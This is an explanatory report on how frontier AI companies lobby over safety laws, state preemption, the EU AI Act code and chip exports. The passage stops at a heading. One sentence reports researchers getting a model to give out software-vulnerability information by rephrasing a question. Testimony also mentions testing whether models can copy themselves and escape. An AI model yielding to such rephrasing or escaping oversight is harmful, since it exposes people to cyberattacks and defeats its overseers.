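# What frontier AI developers ask of governments: their positions on regulation, public spending and international competition

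## The companies, what they want from governments, and how they seek it

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. They try to shape the laws, public budgets and trade rules that affect AI by publishing proposals, testifying before legislators, hiring lobbyists and paying for election campaigns. Their positions cover safety testing, the division of power between the federal government and the states, public money for data centres and research, and the sale of advanced chips to China.

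Most industries lobby governments, but few also describe their own products as a possible danger to everyone. Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Anyone who believes that has a reason to want strict rules. But these companies also have products to sell and very large bills to pay, which gives them reasons to want loose rules, or rules that hurt their rivals more.

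### What the companies sell and what they need

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, mainly to businesses. It took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq exchange that November. It has also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI makes ChatGPT and sells its GPT models to other firms. Google trains the Gemini models and, like Microsoft, runs one of the largest cloud businesses, renting out computing power. Microsoft built the Iowa supercomputer on which OpenAI developed GPT-4. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising and has released the weights (the numbers that training produces) of many of its models, so anyone can download and run them. xAI, which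 makes the chatbot Grok, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

These rivals are also one another's customers and shareholders. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at its offering price, and Microsoft bought shares alongside the listing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that Anthropic must spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not it uses the capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company has also agreed to pay SpaceX's AI arm up to $120.5 billion. A rule that slowed the training of large models would therefore cost cloud sellers as well as developers, and Google would be affected as both.

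These companies first need permission from governments to operate. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. According to media reports recounted in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), the order originated with Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable to give out information on software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question and took the finding to the White House. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said that rival models could find the same ones. On 30 June it announced that the government had relaxed the controls (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic did not dispute that a government should have such a power, but in a statement carried by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a process set out in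 statute and "grounded in technical facts".

Governments are also customers. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Talks over how the military could use Claude later broke down. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. In March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes, which allowed it to forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products. A federal court in California struck down one designation in August as retaliation for the company's public statements, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. As Herbert Smith Freehills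 Kramer put it in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government "only had to win once". Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

AI developers also need data centres and advanced chips. Data centres require land, electricity and local consent, and consent has become harder to get. The Italian article *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026) reports that Democratic and Republican candidates had together spent more than $35 million on advertisements against data centres by August 2026. The chips come mostly from Taiwan, and export controls (government limits on selling such chips and the machines that make them) determine which foreign competitors can buy them.

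Finally, the companies need protection from lawsuits. A coalition of advocacy organisations has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A new law can increase developers' legal risk by creating new grounds to sue, or reduce it by shielding those who follow a set procedure, so a bill's liability clauses may matter more to a company than its safety clauses.

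### How they seek it

Some of the ways in which companies press for these things leave a full public text behind, and others leave almost nothing.

| Channel | What the public can see | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Published proposals | The whole text | Changes the company asks for later |
| Replies to government consultations | Usually the whole text | Follow-up meetings |
| Letters on bills | The text, if the company or a legislator releases it | Unreleased letters and drafts |
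| Testimony | Transcript and written statement | Briefings before and after |
| Registered lobbying | Spending, subjects, and the bodies contacted | What the lobbyist asked for |
| Trade associations | The association's own statements and filings | Which member pushed for what |
| Election spending | Donors to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections | Donors to some nonprofit groups |

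The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires the disclosures that make up the federal lobbying record. A lobbying firm registers each client with the House and the Senate, on a form like Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* (2025), and files reports every quarter. Those reports can show that a company lobbied on a particular bill, but not whether it wanted the bill passed, weakened or killed, so readers need the letters and proposals to interpret the spending figures.

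Private contact matters even for companies that publish a great deal. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Amodei only outlined Anthropic's research on biological weapons and offered any senator a more detailed private briefing. He had good reason to withhold the details, which could help an attacker, but withholding them also meant that the public could not check the evidence behind his request for regulation.

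Companies can act together through trade associations and industry bodies. *The need for AGI regulation* (Glenn, 2023) noted that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced one such body, the Frontier Model Forum, the day after Amodei testified. The forum's stated purposes were safety, best practices and collaboration.

Stock market filings are a newer kind of record. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose its risks, and investors can sue over misleading statements, so shading the truth in a prospectus is riskier than in a blog post. In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that it had supported political groups and expected to continue. It also warned that its views on AI safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).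 Readers disagree about how frank the document is. Nolan counted about 94 pages of risk factors and thought them perhaps the wildest that any company going public had disclosed, while thezvi thought Anthropic was playing the danger down and trying to sound like a normal company.

### Statutes, thresholds and testing bodies

In the United States, both Congress and the fifty state legislatures can pass laws on AI. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Both are called preemption. Under a milder form, floor preemption, Congress overrides only state rules that are weaker than the federal ones. If Congress preempts state laws and puts little in their place, the new federal law reduces regulation overall.

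In July 2023 seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including a promise to test their models. Such commitments bind only the companies that make them, for as long as they choose to keep them, whereas a regulator or court can enforce a statute against every company it covers. Amodei, whose company was one of the seven, told senators a few days later that legislation could go further by making such tests mandatory and requiring models to pass before release.

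The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the federal body that tests advanced models. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five developers' proposals and finds that OpenAI now proposes making CAISI the government's central testing body but does not address whether it should also be able to halt a release.

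Many laws and bills use a training compute threshold to define which models they cover. The threshold is a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, usually 10^25 or 10^26. A model's training compute is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed achieved in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the lower threshold and below the higher one.

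A regulator can apply a compute threshold before anyone knows what a model can do, and small developers can tell at once that they are exempt. But the threshold doesn't account for improvements in algorithms. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) described the power of an AI system as roughly the product of the number of chips, their speed and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. A compute threshold captures only the first two. Amodei estimated that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take an eighth as many, 1.25 × 10^25, in three years, so a model with the same abilities could fall below a threshold that once covered it.

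### The proposals of 2023

The companies' public positions on these matters go back to the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified under oath before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence; safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape; and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. When Senator Lindsey Graham remarked that losing a licence could put a company out of business, Altman agreed that the agency should have that power.

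When Senator Mazie Hirono pressed him on how a licensing scheme could work, Altman said he meant it for models as they approached artificial general intelligence, meaning systems about as capable as people across most kinds of work, and not for what models could do in 2023. Most of the burden would therefore come later. Even so, he asked for more regulation than the other company witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, who wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone. Altman's position was closer to that of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, who proposed a safety review like the one for new drugs and an agency that could recall products.

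A week later Microsoft endorsed Altman's call and added detail. *Governing AI*, which the company published in May 2023, proposed a new regulator and two kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train and deploy "highly capable" models. They would have to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks, let internal and outside experts test the model before release, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Operators of the data centres that run such models would need the other, with conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and possibly export controls. Developers would also have to "know the cloud" on which their models run, and cloud operators would in some cases have to know who was using a model, much as banks must verify who their customers are. Microsoft would first use a compute threshold to decide which models counted as highly capable, but it called this imperfect and unlikely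 to last, and planned to replace it with a threshold based on capabilities.

The second licence covered a business that Microsoft was already in. An established cloud company could meet such conditions more easily than a newcomer, and Microsoft also offered to help governments set both the threshold and the licence requirements. Critics of such arrangements fear regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Microsoft answered that others could build their own licensed data centres and that developers would have several vendors. Both points have some merit. In 2023 few people outside the large developers knew enough about frontier models to write the requirements, but those developers stood to gain from how they were written.

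Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023. He based his case on a forecast that within two to three years AI might be able to supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon, which the models of the day could fill in only partly and unreliably. He recommended securing the supply chain, from chipmaking machines to stored models, and requiring models to pass tests at regular checkpoints during training and again before release. He also asked for public funding of the science of measurement, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, overseeing the work. He conceded that strict standards might bring "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

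Congress did not create the licensing agency. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted his tone with that of his earlier appearance.

### Five questions for any proposal

Two proposals can both call for "regulation" and agree on very little. Five questions bring out the differences.

The proposals differ on which models the rules would cover. Altman and Microsoft meant only the most capable models, while Amodei spoke at one point of mandatory tests for all models. Another question is whether the developer, a government body or an outside evaluator judges if a model is safe, and who chooses and pays the evaluator if it is an outsider. The proposals also differ on who could stop a model. The agency Altman proposed could have withdrawn a licence. Amodei wanted models to pass tests before release but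 named no body with the power to enforce the result, and NIST, his choice to oversee the testing, is a measurement agency.

Two other issues are who should pay for oversight, and for the harm if it fails, and which level of government should decide. Amodei wanted public money for research on testing. Google now proposes a regulatory body funded by the industry, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. Amodei did not mention state law in his 2023 testimony. By November 2026, Anthropic opposed federal preemption of state laws unless the federal law at least matched Anthropic's own proposed standards, and OpenAI was describing state laws as a bridge to a national one.

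## State safety laws: from California's SB 1047 to New York and Illinois

Congress enacted none of the 2023 licensing proposals, and California's legislature took up the subject instead. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The state Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), and both houses passed an amended version at the end of August. The bill gave companies that had asked for mandatory testing a specific text to support or oppose.

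### The duties in SB 1047

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million became the developer of a new covered model. No known model had yet used that much computing power.

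Before training began, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol describing its protections, its tests for "critical harm", and when it would shut a model down. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer had to publish the protocol, with sensitive parts removed, and show the state's attorney general the full version on request.

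SB 1047 let each developer write its own plan, but a court could judge the result. The bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing it. Unlike the agency Altman proposed in 2023, California would not have licensed models in advance. A company could have released a model on its own judgement unless the attorney general persuaded a court to stop it.

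The bill also required developers to be able to halt training and switch off every copy of a model they controlled. Opponents, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that this would kill open-source AI, since nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. Lovely (2024) pointed out in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that Wiener had already amended the bill to exclude such copies. The bill required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, much as Microsoft had suggested a year earlier.

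SB 1047 would have required each developer, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted report. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, under rules set by a state agency. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

SB 1047's liability clauses would have let the attorney general sue for damages and for penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. The penalties would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how both compared with competitors' practice.

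The bill also provided for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, but did not create the cluster itself. Setting up the consortium depended on a later budget vote.

### The companies' letters

For months the largest companies let trade associations speak for them on SB 1047, but that changed in June 2024 (Korte and Gardiner, 2024, *Big Tech and the little guy*). Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent, and that this would discourage them from releasing models openly. He also objected to the bill's safety tests, writing that no benchmarks for them existed (quoted in *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Washington Examiner).

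Google's head of AI policy, Alice Friend, wrote that the bill would hurt innovation without doing much about known risks. A legislative analysis cited in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* listed Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having "concerns". A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was neutral but preferred a national law. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters to lawmakers.

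The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, made liability a core objection. In its request for a veto, CCIA (2024) argued that developers would be liable for any harm from models that others had built on theirs. This overstates the bill, which required that a developer had breached a duty and excluded harms that the developer's own work had not materially enabled. The objection had more merit for open models, because the original developer remained responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned below the bill's threshold and could not stop them from removing the safeguards.

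OpenAI came out against the bill late. In a letter of 21 August 2024 signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, OpenAI (2024) argued that biological, nuclear and similar risks were matters of national security, for which federal agencies had the expertise. It added that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists, and that engineers and companies might leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state bodies enforcing the safety protocols but not to the protocols themselves. The warning that companies might leave was weak, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. Two days after Kwon's letter, former employees told Newsom and legislative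 leaders in the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) that companies racing to build general AI might create systems capable of critical harm.

Elon Musk broke with the other developers over SB 1047, although xAI would have had to comply with it. On 26 August he posted on X that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill.

### What Anthropic asked for and got

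Anthropic sent the most detailed requests. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written, but would if the legislature made all the changes the company proposed. It wanted to replace what it called pre-harm enforcement with deterrence. Under its plan, developers would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but the state would not dictate the contents. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a terrorist or other third party had done the harm.

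Anthropic defended the idea by contrasting AI with laptops. A court would not blame a laptop maker for an attack planned on its machine, because the maker could not have prevented it. But AI developers can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic thought they had a duty to investigate such misuse and take reasonable steps against it. Anthropic also had a practical reason to resist detailed rules. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a single product launch had exposed many ambiguities.

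Deterrence is weaker when the damage could exceed anything a company can pay. Anthropic later gave investors a warning that supports this concern, saying the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Wiener liked most of Anthropic's suggestions but hesitated over the one to rely on deterrence, and Lovely quoted a Vox report that safety groups were disappointed.

The compromise gave Anthropic much of what it wanted. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator, as well as the criminal penalties for perjury and a section on uniform pricing. He limited the largest penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, and made the quality of a company's protocol a factor in court. "We accepted a number of very reasonable amendments," he told Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*. He kept the checks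 on cloud customers, the whistleblower rights for contractors and the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. The attorney general could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred.

On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried that the audit rules were ambiguous and the injunction power too broad. It disagreed with OpenAI about leaving regulation to Congress. Anthropic said federal law might be better in theory, but it doubted that Congress would act in time and thought California could draw on federal expertise. The bill already directed developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute.

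### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued in his veto message that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, regardless of where and how people used a system.

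The first objection had some merit. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have updated the compute threshold, but the $100 million cost minimum would have stayed. However, a law covering smaller models would have applied to many of the start-ups that opponents wanted to protect. The second objection fits everyday harms, such as those from a biased hiring tool, better than catastrophic ones, because a general chatbot could help someone make a weapon whatever its intended use.

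When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom disagreed with those who said California had no role in matters touching national security, and wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did not act. He did not adopt OpenAI's main argument against the bill or give liability as a reason for the veto.

### SB 53 and OpenAI's request for other ways to comply

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) kept a threshold of 10^26 operations, the kind of size test Newsom had criticised. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

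These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. SB 53 kept the plan for CalCompute.

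The successor law dropped much of SB 1047, including the shutdown capability, the compulsory audits, the duties on cloud operators and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It gave the state no power to block a release, though the state opened a consultation on the subject in October 2026. Anthropic had requested the 15-day deadline in 2024. The whistleblower protections no longer covered contractors.

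The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, cut from $10 million by a late amendment, according to a September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis. Anthropic took in about $1 million in revenue every twelve minutes during the first nine months of 2026. The state can fine a company for breaking the framework the company itself wrote, which gives the company a reason to promise little in it.

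In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic called transparency essential but warned that transparency alone could let companies declare very weak safety practices and risk only public disapproval. It wanted stronger incentives, such as greater liability. SB 53 contained no liability clause, yet Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, saying that federal rules would be better but that AI would keep advancing in the meantime. Anthropic also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, but under SB 53 a state department can only recommend new definitions, which the legislature must then enact.

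The Assembly's analysis of SB 53 listed Anthropic as the only frontier developer in support. Among technology trade groups, the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless amended. Meta took a milder position than in 2024. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* reported that a Meta spokesman called the bill a step towards balanced regulation, with room for improvement.

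OpenAI instead asked California to accept federal and international commitments. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom of 11 August 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), proposed treating a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. He argued that federal bodies could run tests that a state could not, including ones that need sensitive information and national security expertise. He also warned against a liability regime that would drive small developers out, and against a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to a 1970 environmental law that OpenAI (2025), in a post about the letter, said had made it much harder to build housing in California.

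Lehane was right about the testing, but an agreement to let CAISI test a model for national security risks does not oblige a company to publish a safety framework, report incidents to California or protect whistleblowers. His proposal would have let companies be deemed compliant with state law without meeting its requirements. The legislature granted a much narrower exception. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal standard in place of SB 53's incident-reporting rules if the standard is at least equivalent. Compliance with the EU code does not qualify, and the exception does not cover the rest of SB 53.

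### New York and Illinois

In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report incidents within 72 hours. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it.

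Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored both of Wiener's bills, says OpenAI first weakened the act by pressing Hochul to bring it close to California's law. Calvin is a party to the dispute, and OpenAI subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53. But Lehane's account supports part of Calvin's claim. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, Lehane said he and his colleagues had particular success shaping the California and New York laws through the governors. Newsom's spokeswoman denied that any one party had outsized influence.

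Illinois's SB 315 combined the disclosure and reporting duties of California and New York with mandatory third-party audits. OpenAI endorsed it in spring 2026. Calvin told Politico that he had expected the company to push for a version without audits, and called the endorsement a pleasant surprise.

WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had backed a second Illinois bill, SB 3444. The bill would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Anthropic opposed it. The disagreement goes back to Anthropic's 2024 proposal, which would have left a company with a poor safety plan more exposed to lawsuits, whereas SB 3444 would have helped protect such a company if it published the required reports.

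| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes, with a duty of reasonable care | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours | Yes |
| Outside audits | Every year | No | No | Yes |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | None reported |
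| Penalties and liability | 10–30% of training compute cost, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Little new liability, according to Politico |
| In favour | Musk; Anthropic, with doubts, once amended | Anthropic; Meta, with reservations | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Against, or seeking changes | OpenAI, Google, Meta | OpenAI | OpenAI, before signing, according to Calvin | |

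### The four California bills of 2026

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, all of which had passed the legislature. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, described them as follows:

- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency.
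- SB 1119 would require age checks, parental controls, risk assessments and audits for companion chatbots used by children.
- AB 1864 would make companies that synthesise genes, or sell the equipment for it, follow federal screening standards.

OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. He also wrote that OpenAI had "supported" SB 53, but that overstates the company's letter, in which it asked for other ways to comply and did not mention the bill by number. Newsom signed two of the four bills, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

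AB 1864 imposes its duties on gene-synthesis companies, so OpenAI gave up little by endorsing it. SB 813 and AB 1405 concern auditors, and they matter more if other laws require audits, as SB 315 would.

### Venue, liability or the duties themselves

One explanation for this record is that companies accepted the safety duties all along and objected only to who imposed them. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, offered a version of this as the sympathetic reading of OpenAI's conduct. By then the company was proposing audits and incident reports that closely resembled those in the bill it had helped to defeat. Its 2024 letter mostly argued that regulation should be federal rather than state. But OpenAI later endorsed safety laws in three states, which it would not have done if it opposed such laws on principle. Lehane gave Politico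 a more practical explanation, saying that Democratic states were going to regulate anyway and the open question was what kind of regulation they would choose. OpenAI still prefers a federal law, and calls its work in the states "reverse federalism".

Liability explains more of the companies' opposition to SB 1047 than the bill's other requirements do. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice (now Encode) told The Markup in 2024 that "liability is alien to tech" and that this was what worried the companies. Meta and CCIA both made it one of their main arguments, and opposition softened after SB 53 dropped SB 1047's liability clauses. OpenAI later endorsed SB 315, which included compulsory audits, among the more intrusive duties in SB 1047, but added little new liability. The comparison is imperfect because two years had passed. By then, models were far more capable, and large developers already did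 most of what the new rules required, as The Next Web observed of OpenAI's federal proposals. Complying with such rules adds little to an established company's costs but more to a smaller competitor's.

Neither explanation fits every company. Anthropic wanted the state to give companies fewer instructions in advance and hold them more liable after a catastrophe. Meta disputed the tests themselves. Both had a serious argument, which Anthropic made most fully, that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so a detailed rule written in 2024 might have locked in bad ones. Lovely answered that the companies applied this caution only to regulation, since they did not wait for the science of safety to mature before building more powerful models.

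## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024 and, in July 2025, published a code of practice that sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with it. American developers had been lobbying over the Act since at least 2022 and over the code since its first drafts. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to accept the code in place of state requirements.

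### What the Act and the code require

The Act began as a law about uses of AI. In 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to ban some applications, regulate risky ones strictly and leave most of the rest alone, according to *Byte by byte* (2023) by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. ChatGPT fitted this scheme badly because people could use it for almost anything, so lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose models.

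Every provider of such a model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act presumes that a model carries such "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold.

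The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models itself and order changes. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 per cent of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53.

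Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, which came out on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, and its third, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), applies to those whose models carry systemic risk. The third chapter requires signers to evaluate their models throughout the models' life. They must often match the state of the art in managing risk, unless a less advanced method can rule the risk out. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the code, while others must show it by other means.

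### OpenAI and the high-risk category

In June 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials in Brussels that they feared the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on the Commission's record of the meeting and a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to officials in September 2022.

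In the white paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, though others could put it to high-risk uses. The company opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its output could pass for human work, and said labelling such output would be enough. It wanted exemptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. It also wanted to be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first.

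The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It put a shorter list of duties on "foundation models", a new category that OpenAI said it had supported. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The documents are better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than of how much it influenced the result, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes.

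By the time the Parliament voted, Altman had asked the US Senate to license the most capable models. He had also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a threat he soon withdrew. These positions are compatible in principle, since he wanted licences for future systems far more capable than GPT-3. But OpenAI had cited its existing safety measures as a reason to stay out of the strict category, and had not proposed making them compulsory. A Commission source told Perrigo that, at the 2022 meeting, the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

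### Drafting the code

The final negotiations on the Act in December 2023 left much of the detail on general-purpose models to the code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that developers had much better access to the drafters than anyone else. Developers attended special workshops with the experts in charge, and fifteen US companies made up nearly half of those reportedly invited.

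About 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops and, according to participants, never received the minutes. In their own meetings they had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got one workshop, after the third draft, and one participant said organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Google complained to the Commission that other groups heavily outweighed developers. Those groups did outnumber developers, but they had less access.

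The two groups also obtained confidential lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the list of risks that developers must assess to an optional list. The third draft made this change and also replaced a duty to check the copyright status of outside datasets with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. The identical wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated. The changes match their requests, but the drafters may have had their own reasons for making them. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared the EU was weakening it under pressure from the companies and the Trump administration.

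A further allegation was that consultants who supported the drafting had conflicts of interest. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and another, the think tank CEPS, had the largest technology companies among its paying members. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman. This evidence is weaker, because insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments, and a professor of public management whom the groups consulted said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest.

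Developers' main leverage was that they could refuse to sign the code. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that it would be "a joke" without them. Developers used this leverage mostly on matters other than catastrophic risk. The risks they had to assess included nuclear risks and loss of human oversight. A source at a non-profit said that resistance to outside evaluation was nothing compared with the resistance on copyright. Some lobbyists did oppose outside evaluation. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper from early 2025 in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that compulsory third-party risk assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks.

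### Who signed

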